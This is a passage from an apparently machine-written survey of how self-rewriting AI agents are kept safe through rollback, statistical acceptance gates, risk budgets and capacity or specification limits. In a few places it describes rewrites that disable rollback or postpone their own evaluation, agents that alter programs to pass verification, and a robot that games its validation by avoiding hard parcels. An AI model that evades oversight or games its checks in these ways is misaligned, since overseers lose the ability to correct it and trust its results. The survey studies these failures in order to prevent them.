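| Code and tool versions | Old code calls functions that no longer work the same way |
| Memory, with its summaries and search indices | The old robot acts on the failed robot's conclusions |
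| Permissions and stored plans | The old robot keeps access or plans that only the new one needed |

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, recommend that rollback restore a whole set of compatible versions, because an old grasping policy may no longer work with a revised memory format. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that rollback should include steps for converting data back, and calls for a tested recovery procedure instead of an informal instruction to bring back the old prompt. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that rollback should also cover material the agent has shared with others.

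The records of the trial are an exception to rollback. If the robot also restored its log to the earlier version, it would lose the record that the new learning rule had failed and might adopt it again. It would also lose the record of how much of its risk budget it had used. The success-story algorithm avoids this by never resetting its clock or its reward total. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* does something similar with an agent's bad memories, as the discussion of late faults below explains.

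The agent has to save the old state before making a change. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards the settings contain only the 60, so the agent can't tell from them what to restore. Sah and colleagues asked a language model for one change to an agent's settings, tools or other surrounding software in each of 600 tasks. Of the 478 changes that improved the agent, 197 failed a test of whether their undo procedures worked from a range of starting states. Better feedback alone could not have fixed most of these procedures, because the language they were written in lacked the necessary operations. When the researchers added operations for ordered lists, files and network connections, a reference procedure could undo 191 of the 197 changes.

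A language model can't be relied on to reconstruct a lost version either. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, tested this on an airline customer-service agent. Restoring a saved prompt returned the agent to its old behaviour, within the normal variation between runs. They then hid the old prompt and asked a model to undo the change. In each of its three attempts, between 75% and 90% of tasks had their original outcome, compared with 98% for two runs of the unchanged agent. The three attempts were very similar, so they are weak evidence about how well models reconstruct lost versions in general.

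### Who triggers it, and how late a fault may show

The agent is often the first to have evidence that something is wrong, so it makes sense to let it ask for a rollback. Giving it full control over rollbacks is riskier, because it could then reverse its designers' repairs. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a compromise for agents that get stuck during a long task. The agent calls a read-only tool and gives a reason, but the call itself changes nothing in the environment. For self-modifying robots, Luo and colleagues want a separately controlled service to hold the emergency stop and the authority to approve new versions. That service would be a natural choice to carry out rollbacks too, whether or not the agent has asked for one.

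Some faults take a long time to appear. The robot's new learning rule might look excellent until the mix of parcels changes in December and η is too low for the robot to adapt. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* cites studies of corrupted memories that stay inactive and influence an agent much later. The designers need to keep old versions for at least as long as the slowest fault they hope to catch takes to appear.

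By the time an agent discovers a faulty rewrite, it may have built a lot on it. If the third of 40 rewrites turns out to be bad, an agent that keeps its rewrites on a stack can undo it only by also undoing the 37 that followed. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) tries to be more selective. It traces which of an agent's claims, plans and actions depended on a faulty memory, spares those with independent support, and reruns only the affected steps that matter for the answer. It keeps the faulty memories for auditing but stops the agent from using them. This works when the agent has a record of what depended on what. A faulty learning rule has changed nearly every parameter since its adoption, so there may be no way to remove its influence and keep the rest.

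### What stays done

Luo and colleagues write that even a complete rollback "restores only computational state", so it does not repair a crushed parcel or a worn gripper. *Always-On Agents* (2026) distinguishes restoring an agent's internal state from undoing its outside effects, such as a payment or a deletion. Among the systems it surveyed, rollback was the rarest capability, and undoing outside effects was rarer still.

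Some effects can be compensated for. A shop can refund a mistaken charge, although the customer may already have missed a rent payment. Disclosed information is harder to compensate for, since nobody can make a recipient forget a customer's address. The robot also can't get back the weeks it trained under a bad rule, or find out which better rule it would have discovered in that time. Restoring the old version returns it to the same point in its search, but with less of its lifetime left to continue.

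Wang and Qi measured part of this on their airline agent. While three approved changes were live, they altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond ordinary variation. Twenty tasks switched from success to failure and 18 switched the other way, so the average score barely moved. A criterion based on average reward, like that of the success-story algorithm, would have given almost no reason to undo the changes.

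### Do reversible rewrites need less proof?

Suppose four in five of a robot's new learning rules are bad, and a bad one reduces its reward by 2 units a day until someone notices after ten days. A good rule adds 1 unit a day for a year. Out of five trials, the four bad rules lose 80 units and the good one gains 365, so the robot should try them all, even though it expects most to fail. Requiring strong evidence for each rule might lose more reward than it saved.

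Suppose that each bad trial also has a one in a hundred chance of wrecking an arm worth 10,000 units. This adds an expected loss of 400 units over the four bad trials, so the five trials are no longer worth making. Restoring a saved copy of the old rule would not recover that loss. An agent that can undo a rewrite can therefore try it on weaker evidence that it is useful, but the agent still needs strong evidence in advance that the trial will not do permanent damage.

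Experiments with loose gates have had mixed results. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated pushing task in which a learner that adopted every update learned better than learners whose updates had to pass either of two statistical gates. They also describe simulated robot tasks in which accepting every revision made the agent worse within a few rounds. Requiring each new version to beat the old one raised success on those tasks from 51% to 67%. How much harm a loose gate does seems to depend heavily on how good the proposer is.

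The argument also assumes that somebody will notice a bad rewrite. If the robot's only score is parcels per hour, a faster and rougher robot will pass every checkpoint, and nobody will restore the saved copy. Wang and Qi found a related problem on their company's platform. In 9 of 37 configurations, a language model that judged training data returned the same score however unbalanced the data were, and it reported no error. They conclude that easy rollback can't make up for a weak verifier. They would let a change go live without human approval only if the old version is saved and someone has measured the verifier's reliability. This rule comes from one platform, and they tested it only on changes to prompts.

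A rewrite can also disable rollback. It might delete the saved versions to free up memory, or alter the score that triggers a rollback. A mild form of this problem existed in the original success-story experiments. In the function-learning task, the next checkpoint came only after the learner had collected five more rewards, so a change that stopped the rewards would also have postponed its own evaluation. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that self-modifications can temporarily protect the learner from evaluation in this way. The agent doesn't need to intend this, because harmful changes that delay checkpoints last longer than other harmful changes.

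Designers can remove much of this risk by putting the saved versions, the clock, the reward records and the trigger in the protected layer. In the 1997 experiments, the learner could change only the probabilities of its instructions, and none of those instructions could access the stack. The protected layer should also set a deadline for the next checkpoint, even if no rewards have arrived.

Harm can occur before it is detected, so the limits have to be in place before the trial begins. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying irreversible actions in advance and controlling them more strictly. The robot could try its new learning rule on a hundred cheap parcels, with a cap on its grip force and a person at the stop button.

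## Rewriting with a statistical certificate and a fixed risk budget

A statistical gate is meant to stop most bad rewrites before they go live, while rollback limits the damage afterward. The gate accepts a candidate only if its lead over the incumbent is unlikely to be due to luck, and a risk budget can limit the gate's mistakes over the agent's lifetime. Biostatisticians studied how errors build up over many updates to medical software several years before researchers studied the same problem in self-improving agents.

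### Bio-creep in medical software

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration approved medical algorithms only in a "locked" form, and every later update needed its own review. The agency then proposed letting a company agree on an update procedure in advance and then deploy changes without further approval. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied what would happen if an automatic rule approved a long series of such updates.

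Their concern came from drug trials, some of which only require a new drug to be not much worse than the current one. If each trial uses the most recently approved drug as its standard, the small permitted losses can add up, which statisticians call bio-creep. The same could happen with the warehouse robot. If its gate lets each new learning rule be up to 1% slower than the last, 40 rewrites could leave the robot at 67% of its original speed, even if every test was correct.

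Feng and colleagues simulated software that classifies patients as sick or healthy. They measured its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it classifies as sick, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than five percentage points. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. The measure that fell alternated from one proposal to the next, so any two consecutive updates together lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

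One approval rule compared each proposal only with the latest approved version, at a 5% error level. Over 200 rounds it approved about nine updates, and both measures fell from about 0.79 to 0.72. Another rule required each proposal to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far and capped the expected number of bad approvals. It approved about one update and kept both measures near 0.78.

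Comparing every proposal with the original version doesn't solve the problem either, because once the software has improved, it can lose most of its gains and still pass. In a simulation where the proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better, this rule approved more than 40 updates and finished at 0.75 on both measures. The rule that compared proposals only with the latest version finished at 0.80.

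The error cap covered only a window of 15 rounds, and tests outside that window stopped counting against the budget. Without such a window, the rule would use up its budget without regaining any, until it could hardly approve anything. Feng and colleagues concluded that their rules could not control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggested that human experts might do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule handling the updates in between.

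### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues is stricter than this. A candidate has to beat the incumbent, and the risk budget covers the agent's whole life with no refunds. Wu and colleagues published the design in October 2025 and rewrote it in September 2026, with new experiments and a narrower account of what the old ones had established. In the rewritten design, an attempt to adopt a candidate goes as follows:

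1. The proposer picks a candidate using development data, and a cheap screening test drops it if it shows no promise.
2. The system freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the plan for the test.
3. It sets the error level for this attempt. For the *k*-th attempt and a lifetime budget δ, one choice is αₖ = δ/(*k*(*k* + 1)).
4. It draws fresh test cases, runs both versions on each case and records the difference in score.
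5. It accepts the candidate only if the test rules out, at level αₖ, that the true average gain is zero or less. The attempt uses up αₖ whatever the result.

Running both versions on the same cases matters because some parcels are harder than others. If the candidate happened to get the easy ones, it would look better than it is.

The lifetime theorem puts a limit of δ on the probability that the agent ever accepts a candidate with no true gain, however many attempts it makes. To prove it, let *F*ₖ be the event that attempt *k* ends in a false acceptance. Whatever happened before attempt *k*, a valid test has a chance of at most αₖ of passing a candidate that is no improvement. Averaging over all possible histories gives P(*F*ₖ) ≤ αₖ. The total risk is at most the sum of these limits, and 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), so

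P(*F*₁ or *F*₂ or …) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … = δ × [(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + …] = δ

Each negative term cancels the positive term after it, which leaves only the 1.

The proof holds even if the proposer studies every earlier result, builds new candidates from what it finds, and makes attempts that depend on each other in any way. But the candidate must be frozen before the proposer sees the current test cases. Fresh random draws from one fixed pool of images satisfy this condition even if earlier attempts used the same pool, because nothing in the past affects which images are drawn next. However, an agent that learned the pool's peculiarities through repeated feedback could keep improving its score on that pool without getting better at anything else.

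If no false acceptance occurs, every accepted version scores higher on average than the one before it, so bio-creep is impossible. With δ at 5%, this holds with a probability of at least 95%, provided that the scoring method and the source of test cases stay the same and the agent installs exactly what it tested.

The statistical method is not new. In the simulations, the gate made exactly the same decisions as a standard procedure for dividing an error budget across a stream of tests. Wu and colleagues' contribution is to apply such a procedure to rewrites that persist and shape later candidates.

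### Tests that stay valid under repeated looks

The image experiment used a test with a fixed sample size, which is valid for only one look at the result. If the robot's gate checked after every batch of parcels and stopped at the first favourable result, it would have many chances to get one by luck, and the real error rate would exceed the stated one. An anytime-valid test keeps the error rate within the stated level no matter how often someone checks the result or when they stop.

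Wu and colleagues also use an anytime-valid test, which works like a bet. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, applies a simple form of it to agents that edit their own prompts. The gate starts with a wealth of 1 and ignores cases on which both versions succeed or both fail. On every other case it bets a fraction λ of its wealth that the candidate was the one that succeeded:

- if the candidate succeeded, wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ;
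- if the incumbent succeeded, wealth is multiplied by 1 − λ.

The gate accepts the candidate as soon as its wealth reaches 1/α. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. The chance that the wealth is at least 20 after any given bet is then at most 1 in 20. Ville's inequality extends this limit to the highest wealth ever reached, so the gate may check after every bet.

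With λ = 0.5 and α = 5%, eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6 and the threshold is 20. A lifetime budget of 5% raises the threshold to 40 on the first attempt, which would take 10 wins in a row, and to 2,200 on the tenth, which would take 19.

ZayxShawn tests each candidate at the 5% level and keeps no lifetime budget. In one experiment, small language models solved school mathematics problems using a prompt that contained a harmful instruction, and removing that instruction was the only large improvement available. A simple gate that kept any edit with a higher score on 40 problems made three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of those changes brought no gain on a larger audit set. The betting test made one change per run, always the right one. When the available improvement was smaller, the more cautious betting test gained 14 percentage points, compared with 18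 for the simple gate.

The case against a lifetime correction is practical. ZayxShawn tried a gate that adjusted for the number of tests, and it sometimes missed the real improvement. But the per-candidate guarantee assumes that the evidence is fair to each candidate, and every round reused the same 40 problems. A prompt tailored to those problems could win its bets without being better in general. ZayxShawn treats the effect of this reuse as an empirical question, while Wu and colleagues avoid the reuse by requiring fresh draws.

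### What a certificate costs

To estimate how much evidence a certificate requires, Wu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. Suppose the difference in score on each pair lies between −1 and 1. If the candidate's true gain is *g*, and the designers want it to pass with probability 1 − β, the number of pairs that suffices is

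*n* = 2 × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))² / *g*²

With a lifetime budget of 5% and an 80% chance of passing, this gives:

| Attempt | Error level | Pairs for a gain of 0.05 | Pairs for a gain of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 8,100 | 51,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 13,100 | 82,000 |
| 40 | 0.003% | 16,200 | 101,000 |

The number of pairs needed depends far more on the size of the gain than on how many rewrites the agent has already attempted. The fortieth attempt needs about twice as many pairs as the first, but a gain of 0.02 needs more than six times as many as a gain of 0.05. An agent that has already made its easy improvements will have mostly small gains left to find.

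If the robot handles one parcel a minute, 51,000 pairs would take 71 days, because both versions have to handle every parcel. That test would compare only two frozen versions of the robot. Certifying the learning-rate rule itself would take 102,000 complete training runs, which at an hour each would take one machine more than 11 years.

Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, so these figures can be much higher than necessary. If the two versions disagree on only one parcel in five, most pairs show no difference and the average varies less. The usual approximation for a paired test then gives about 4,000 pairs for the first attempt at a gain of 0.02. Checking frozen models can also take much less time than training them. In the image experiment, running both networks on the 25,000 draws took about half a minute per attempt, while training took four hours on one graphics card.

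The budget does more harm when the amount of evidence can't grow. In the 40-round simulations, each test could use at most 512 pairs. A candidate with a gain of 0.10 had a 28.7% chance of passing at a flat 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance on the tenth attempt under the lifetime budget. No test using 512 pairs at the tenth attempt's error level could have given the candidate more than a 14.6% chance.

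Part of the remaining shortfall came from the size of the bets. With λ = 0.2, wealth tends to shrink unless the gain is above about 0.10, so a candidate with a gain of 0.05 usually gets further from the threshold the longer the test runs. Wu and colleagues tried a mixture of bet sizes, some suited to weaker gains, and the chance of passing on the tenth attempt fell to 1.7%. They also prove that if the evidence in each test is bounded in a certain way, a gate with this kind of budget accepts only finitely many rewrites.

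### The experiments, old and new

In one experiment, an agent tuned a program that approximates integrals by dividing an interval into pieces. The program had seven settings for the number of pieces, and each proposal moved the setting one or two steps. The program succeeded on a problem if its error was at most 0.001. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 lives under each kind of gate.

| Gate | Lives with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Paired evaluations per life |
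|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test | 0 | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a lifetime budget of 5% | 0 | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 47.22% | 0 |

Every life with a false acceptance included at least one rewrite that made the program worse. Screening alone still achieved most of the improvement over never rewriting. The certificate added less than two points and needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. The flat 5% test did as well as the lifetime budget with slightly fewer evaluations.

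When Wu and colleagues tightened the permitted error to 0.0001, screening made no false acceptances and matched the certificate's final success rate at less than a third of the cost. The value of a certificate therefore depends on how often a cheap test would make mistakes. Neither this experiment nor the 40-round simulations showed that a lifetime budget leads to better agents, so its main support is still its theorem.

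The image network provides a test on a real learning system, but only over two attempts. The accepted candidate gained 11.9 percentage points on the confirmation draws. On 12,804 images not used in any decision, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The rejected candidate would have added only another 0.04 points. Some of the accepted gain came from extra training rather than the new learning rate, since a copy trained for the same 20 additional epochs at the old rate reached 68.8%. A flat 5% test would have made the same two decisions.

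Wu and colleagues no longer count several results from their first version as certified. That version's main success was a 5.51-point gain on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. That figure came from a different baseline comparison, and the 30 properly matched pairs show a gain of 1.54 points. They also withdrew the certified label from gains on CIFAR-10, a simpler image set, and LunarLander, a simulated landing task, because the published lower bounds on both gains were below zero, too low to justify acceptance. They now treat an older ImageNet-100 record of 40 proposals, two of them adopted, as exploratory only.

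Another weakness of the first version's betting test was that it carried wealth over between candidates. A series of good candidates could therefore leave the wealth near or above the threshold when a bad one arrived. In the rewritten version, every candidate starts with a wealth of 1.

### Agents built around a frozen model

Many current agents leave their language model unchanged and rewrite the harness around it: the prompts, tools and code that determine how the model acts. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) presents one such agent, SEA, whose gate is based on the Statistical Gödel Machine. SEA can also adjust a small adapter, a set of probabilities for choosing among short strategy instructions.

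An agent that rewrites itself also changes the data it will produce and the situations in which it will be judged, so a test done before the rewrite may not predict how the agent performs afterward. Sengupta's gate tries to account for this by taking a lower bound on the candidate's gain and subtracting a penalty that grows with the shift in the distribution of rewards. The designers have to supply the constant that scales the penalty, because the agent cannot reliably estimate it while running. Sengupta does not prove that the separate parts keep their guarantees when combined in a self-rewriting loop.

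The gate accepts a rewrite if the corrected bound is above the negative of a small tolerance. If the tolerance is greater than zero, a candidate slightly worse than the incumbent can pass, and repeated acceptances could bring back bio-creep.

Sengupta tested SEA on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. With GPT-5.5 as the base model, the full system solved 34 tasks, compared with 29 for a control with all its algorithms switched off. With GLM 5.2, the full system solved 28 and the control 24. These gains provide little evidence about certificates, because the full system ran without the harness gate. One round of that gate took about 90 minutes, compared with seven for the rest of the system.

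When Sengupta ran the gate on its own, it accepted no rewrites, so the agent stayed in the control configuration. The agent still solved 36 tasks, seven more than in the control run. Because two runs of the same configuration differed by seven tasks, a five-task gain from a single run is weak evidence that the full system helped.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Harness Self-Evolution*, examine why a gate of this kind may stop accepting rewrites. A rewrite that repairs failures can also damage tasks that used to work, so they measure the two effects separately. Let *Z* be the incumbent's failure rate, *L* the gain on failed tasks weighted by how common they are, and *D* the average loss on tasks that used to succeed. Then

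total gain ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*) × *D*

Suppose the robot fails on 4% of parcels and its designers tolerate an average loss of up to 0.05 on the rest. To be cautious, they might assume that every candidate will cause the full tolerated loss, and so set the gate to require *L* to be above 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048. But fixing every failure would gain only 0.04, so no rewrite could pass, even one that fixed them all and damaged nothing.

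The gate can avoid this ceiling by measuring the loss each candidate actually causes, but it then needs more test runs as the agent approaches a perfect score. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs any reliable gate needs grows at least in proportion to 1/*u*, where *u* is the remaining room for improvement. For the method they analyse, a number of runs that grows roughly as 1/*u*² is enough in a case they construct.

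Cai and colleagues also tested a gate on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. Three methods of generating rewrites produced 96 outputs each, and the gate accepted two of the 288. When the outputs were evaluated again on separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of each group appeared to meet the target for a good rewrite. These percentages are uncertain (the interval for the best group was 13.5% to 64.6%), but further runs confirmed that at least one rejected rewrite was a real improvement. Its estimated gain on failed tasks in the original test was 0.146, well above the required 0.05. The gate rejected it because, with only 48 test tasks, the lower bound on the gain was 0.038.

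An agent that has stopped changing may therefore still have good rewrites available. More candidates may not help if there is too little evidence for a good one to pass the gate.

A correctly accepted rewrite can still lead to a dead end. Cai and colleagues construct agents whose first rewrite is a certified improvement but which no later rewrite can improve further. A Gödel machine's target theorem would account for this loss of future gains, but a certificate about the present score does not.

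### Rare disasters, changing conditions and the intended goal

The lifetime theorem is about the average of a declared score, and Wu and colleagues state that it does not limit catastrophic losses. Suppose the robot's new learning rule raises its average score, but on one parcel in 100,000 the robot crushes a battery and starts a fire. A test with 51,000 pairs has about a 60% chance of containing no fire. If a fire did occur, it would score no worse than one dropped parcel on a scale limited to the range from −1 to 1, and a few ordinary successes would outweigh it.

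The designers could set a separate limit on the fire rate and test it directly. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one fire per 100,000 parcels, they would need about 300,000 parcels without a fire. Most designers would want some other protection against fires before running that test.

Changing conditions can also undermine a certificate. Feng and colleagues simulated updates that were worse than the current software on average but better at certain times. Even their error-controlled rule approved some of these updates, and the software ended with a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.63, compared with 0.77 for a version that was never updated. Wu and colleagues warn that giving each period its own share of the budget would not fix this, because the tests are valid only if the sampled cases still represent the conditions of interest.

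The score may also differ from what the designers want. Cai and colleagues show that a guarantee about the score can carry over to the users' real interests if someone can establish a limit on the difference between the two. If the score is never more than 0.01 away from the true value of either version, a certified gain of more than 0.02 must be a real gain. The gate's test data contain only the score, so someone would have to examine the parcels to establish that limit.

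## Rewriting only within limits fixed in advance

A gate accepts or rejects one rewrite at a time, and any of these decisions can be wrong. Designers can also restrict what the agent could become through any series of rewrites, which limits the damage even if the gate accepts a bad one. They might cap how complicated the agent's predictions can become, require its programs to obey a formal rule, or prevent it from changing some of its parts, as Sengupta did by freezing SEA's language model.

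Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, prove that an agent can need limits fixed in advance even if it adopts a rewrite only after a formal proof that the rewrite immediately raises utility. Such an agent can lose the ability to learn tasks it could learn before, because its rewrites keep widening the range of predictors it chooses from.

### What capacity measures

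A predictor is a rule that gives an answer for every input. Suppose the warehouse robot predicts from a parcel's weight whether its grip will hold. Each predictor in the simplest family answers "hold" up to some weight and "slip" above it. For any single parcel, the family contains a predictor that answers "hold" and another that answers "slip", but no predictor in the family answers "slip" for the lighter of two parcels and "hold" for the heavier.

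The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Here it is 1. If the robot instead answers "hold" wherever a polynomial of degree *k* in the weight is positive, the dimension is *k* + 1. Such a polynomial can take any values at *k* + 1 different weights, but it crosses zero at most *k* times, so it cannot alternate between "hold" and "slip" across *k* + 2 parcels.

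A family with a large VC dimension can fit a small set of data by luck. For a family of dimension *K* and *n* random cases, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the family has a measured error within ε of its true error, where

ε = *c* × √((*K* + ln(1/δ)) / *n*)

and *c* is a constant (the formula leaves out some logarithmic factors). The bound holds for all the predictors at once, so it also covers one that the agent picks after seeing the data.

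### The boundary theorem

A learner has a distribution-free guarantee if, for any accuracy and confidence the designers ask for, there is a number of examples that is enough for every mix of parcels. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee exactly when the whole family of predictors it can reach has bounded capacity.

If the capacity is bounded, the agent can choose the predictor with the lowest measured error and apply the formula twice:

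true error of its choice ≤ measured error of its choice + ε ≤ measured error of the best predictor + ε ≤ true error of the best predictor + 2ε

More examples make ε as small as the designers like, however many rewrites came before.

Now suppose the capacity has no bound. For every number of examples *m*, the agent can reach a family that can label some set of 2*m* parcels in every possible way. Suppose the robot meets only those parcels, each equally often, and a coin toss fixes each one's label. Some predictor in the family makes no errors. But after *m* examples the robot has seen at most half the parcels and can only guess about the rest, so its expected error is at least 1/4. Raising *m* does not help, because the agent can also reach a larger family.

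This is a worst case. Real parcels are more regular than coin tosses, so an agent that crosses the boundary may still learn its actual task well, though it loses its guarantee. If it penalises complicated predictors, it can keep a weaker guarantee, in which the number of examples it needs depends on the rule it is trying to learn.

Wang and colleagues require everything the agent adopts to lie inside one reference family of bounded capacity, which the designers fix in advance. Capping each family separately is not enough. A family with only one predictor has a VC dimension of 0. Suppose each rewrite swaps that predictor for another, and the agent can eventually reach every possible table of answers. Every family meets a cap of 0, but together they can label any set of parcels in every way, so the agent can fit any data by choosing which rewrite to adopt.

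### When every step looks useful

An agent can cross the boundary without taking an obviously bad step. Suppose the robot fits a polynomial to data on 20 parcels and considers raising the degree by one. Its best fit to those data cannot get worse, because every cubic, for example, is also a quartic whose leading coefficient is zero. The agent can prove the same for each further increase with a simple calculation. But at degree 19 the polynomial can fit all 20 parcels whatever happened to them, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict the next parcel correctly.

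To prove that an agent will keep raising its capacity, Wang and colleagues also assume that the utility function gives a small bonus for extra capacity, so each rise is a provable gain even when the fit stays the same. Few designers would deliberately include such a bonus. Without it, the gate stops the agent once the fit is perfect, because a further rise brings no provable gain. By then the degree may already be too high for the data to support, as it is with the 20 parcels. The boundary theorem does not depend on the bonus.

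### The Two-Gate rule

To keep an agent on the safe side, Wang and colleagues propose that it adopt a candidate only if two conditions hold:

- on validation data that played no part in training, the candidate's error is lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is a margin the designers choose;
- the candidate belongs to the reference family, whose capacity is at most *K*(*m*), a cap that may rise with the number of training examples *m*.

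Each measured error is within ε of the true one, so the measured gain can exceed the true gain by at most 2ε. The true error must therefore fall by at least τ with every rewrite. If the true error starts at 0.30, the best predictor in the family has an error of 0.10 and τ is 0.01, the agent can adopt at most 20 rewrites. The final predictor also comes close to the best in the family if the agent keeps choosing the best fit to its training data.

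Unlike the Statistical Gödel Machine, this gate can reuse one validation set for any number of rewrites without using up a risk budget, because ε already covers every predictor the agent could propose. The designers must fix the family and the thresholds before looking at the validation data. With *K* = 31, δ = 5% and *c* = 1, an ε of 0.01 requires about 340,000 cases. That is several times as many as the earlier gate needed to test one gain of 0.02, but the designers collect them only once.

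Wang and colleagues tested the rule on a classifier with 150 training cases, whose polynomial features could be raised from degree 0 to degree 30. An agent that accepted every increase in degree that didn't raise its training error ended with a test error of 0.409. The Two-Gate agent stopped early and ended at 0.350. The researchers had flipped 35% of the labels at random, so if these included the test labels, even a perfect classifier would have had a test error of about 0.35.

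The experiment provides less evidence about the capacity cap than about validation. The losing agent did not use validation data, and the cap of 31 would exclude nothing if capacity was counted as the degree plus one. The gate also used *c* = 0.10, which makes ε about 0.075 for 60 validation cases. If a single predictor had a true error of 0.4, its validation error would differ from that by more than ε in almost a quarter of samples, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply.

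The cap is a bigger problem for large neural networks. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating a network's capacity as a constant times *W* ln *W*, where *W* is its number of parameters, and letting the cap grow with the square root of the number of examples. With both constants set to 1, a network with a million parameters would need about 190 trillion examples to stay within the cap, yet such networks often learn well from far fewer. Wang and colleagues reply that one oversized network may do well, but that risk builds up when an agent enlarges itself hundreds of times. Their experiment used polynomials, so it doesn't test this claim on neural networks.

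### A limit on learning rates

A new learning rate leaves the family of predictors unchanged, so the capacity cap does not restrict it. For such rewrites, Wang and colleagues cap the sum of all the learning rates used during training. They bound the expected difference between true error and training error by

*C* × (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_*T*) / *m*

where *C* depends on the problem. The argument compares two training runs whose data differ in one example out of *m*. Each step has a 1 in *m* chance of using that example, and a small η then keeps the two runs close together.

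Suppose the robot trains on 20,000 parcels, taking one step per parcel. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, the sum is 2,000. If the proposed rule lowers the rate to 0.01 after 5,000 parcels, the sum is 650 and the bound falls by about two-thirds. With a cap on the sum, the robot could try any learning-rate rule but would have to stop training once the sum reached it.

The argument assumes that steps on the shared examples do not move the two runs further apart. This holds for convex losses, where every downhill path leads to the same minimum error, but not for neural networks in general. In an experiment with a simple logistic model, the capped agent stopped when its learning rates summed to 2.5, equivalent to 250 steps at its starting rate. It had a smaller gap between test and training loss than an agent that ran for 50,000 steps. However, a small gap does not guarantee a small error,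 since a predictor that ignores its training data has no gap on average but may still predict badly.

Designers may also need a lower limit on memory. Suppose the safe weight for a grip could be any whole number. A controller with a fixed number of internal states can represent only a limited number of thresholds, and the right one may not be among them. Wang and colleagues use such a problem to show that switching to fixed memory can destroy learnability even when the VC dimension is 1.

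### When the agent chooses its own data

These guarantees assume that training and validation cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. An agent that acts in the world breaks this assumption, because its behaviour affects what it sees. Suppose the robot mishandles 5% of sturdy parcels and 40% of fragile ones, and one parcel in ten is fragile, so its overall error is 8.5%. If a rewrite makes it leave fragile parcels for a human colleague, its error on the parcels it handles falls to 5%, although it has learned nothing about gripping. The rewrite could then pass the gate if each version is validated on the parcels it handles.

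A separately collected validation set would prevent this, but it would not represent the parcels the robot handles after the rewrite. Wang and colleagues allow changes to data collection that keep the samples independent and identically distributed, and call for statistical corrections if the selection depends on the labels. To make such a correction, the robot would have to know how its own behaviour had changed the mix of parcels.

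### Limits written as specifications

A limit that holds for every possible input needs no assumption about the distribution. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, have a language model write agent programs that must satisfy a formal specification. It consists of a condition Φ on the input and a condition Ψ on the input and output together. The system accepts a program *f* only with a proof that

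for every input *x*, if Φ(*x*) holds, then Ψ(*x*, *f*(*x*)) holds

Among the accepted programs, it looks for the one with the highest score on a set of training tasks.

Proving what a language model will output would be hopeless, so the program wraps each call to a model in ordinary code:

1. The code asks the model for an answer and checks it against a contract.
2. If the answer fails, the code asks again and tells the model which conditions it broke, up to a limit of five attempts.
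3. If every attempt fails, the code runs a simple fallback program, which a verifier has already proved to satisfy the contract.

For the robot, a contract might keep grip force between 2 and 20 newtons, with a fallback that moves any other value to the nearest limit. The proof that the requested force stays in this range does not depend on the network's parameters, so it would hold for any learning-rate rule the robot adopted, however bad. A force within the range, such as 15 newtons, could still crush a fragile parcel.

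Banerjee and colleagues compared the full method with the same search run without the specification. In the two program-verification tasks, an agent must add notes that help a checker prove a program correct. Without the specification, agents sometimes changed the program instead. In the customer-service tasks, the specification encodes the shop's or airline's policies.

| Task | Score without specification | Score with it | Violations without it | Violations with it |
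|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny (program verification) | 84.8% | 97.0% | 5.1% | 0 |
| DafnyBench (program verification) | 79.2% | 89.1% | 7.9% | 0 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 49.4% | 53.6% | 10.3% | 0 |
| τ²-bench airline (customer service) | 44.7% | 52.6% | 25.5% | 0 |

The limits did not reduce the agents' performance here. Banerjee and colleagues think the specification helped by ruling out shortcuts during the search. The airline result is weak evidence for this, since the difference is only three of the 38 test tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, retraining the model inside a verified program raised its accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0%. There were still no violations, as the theorem predicts for changes to a model's parameters.

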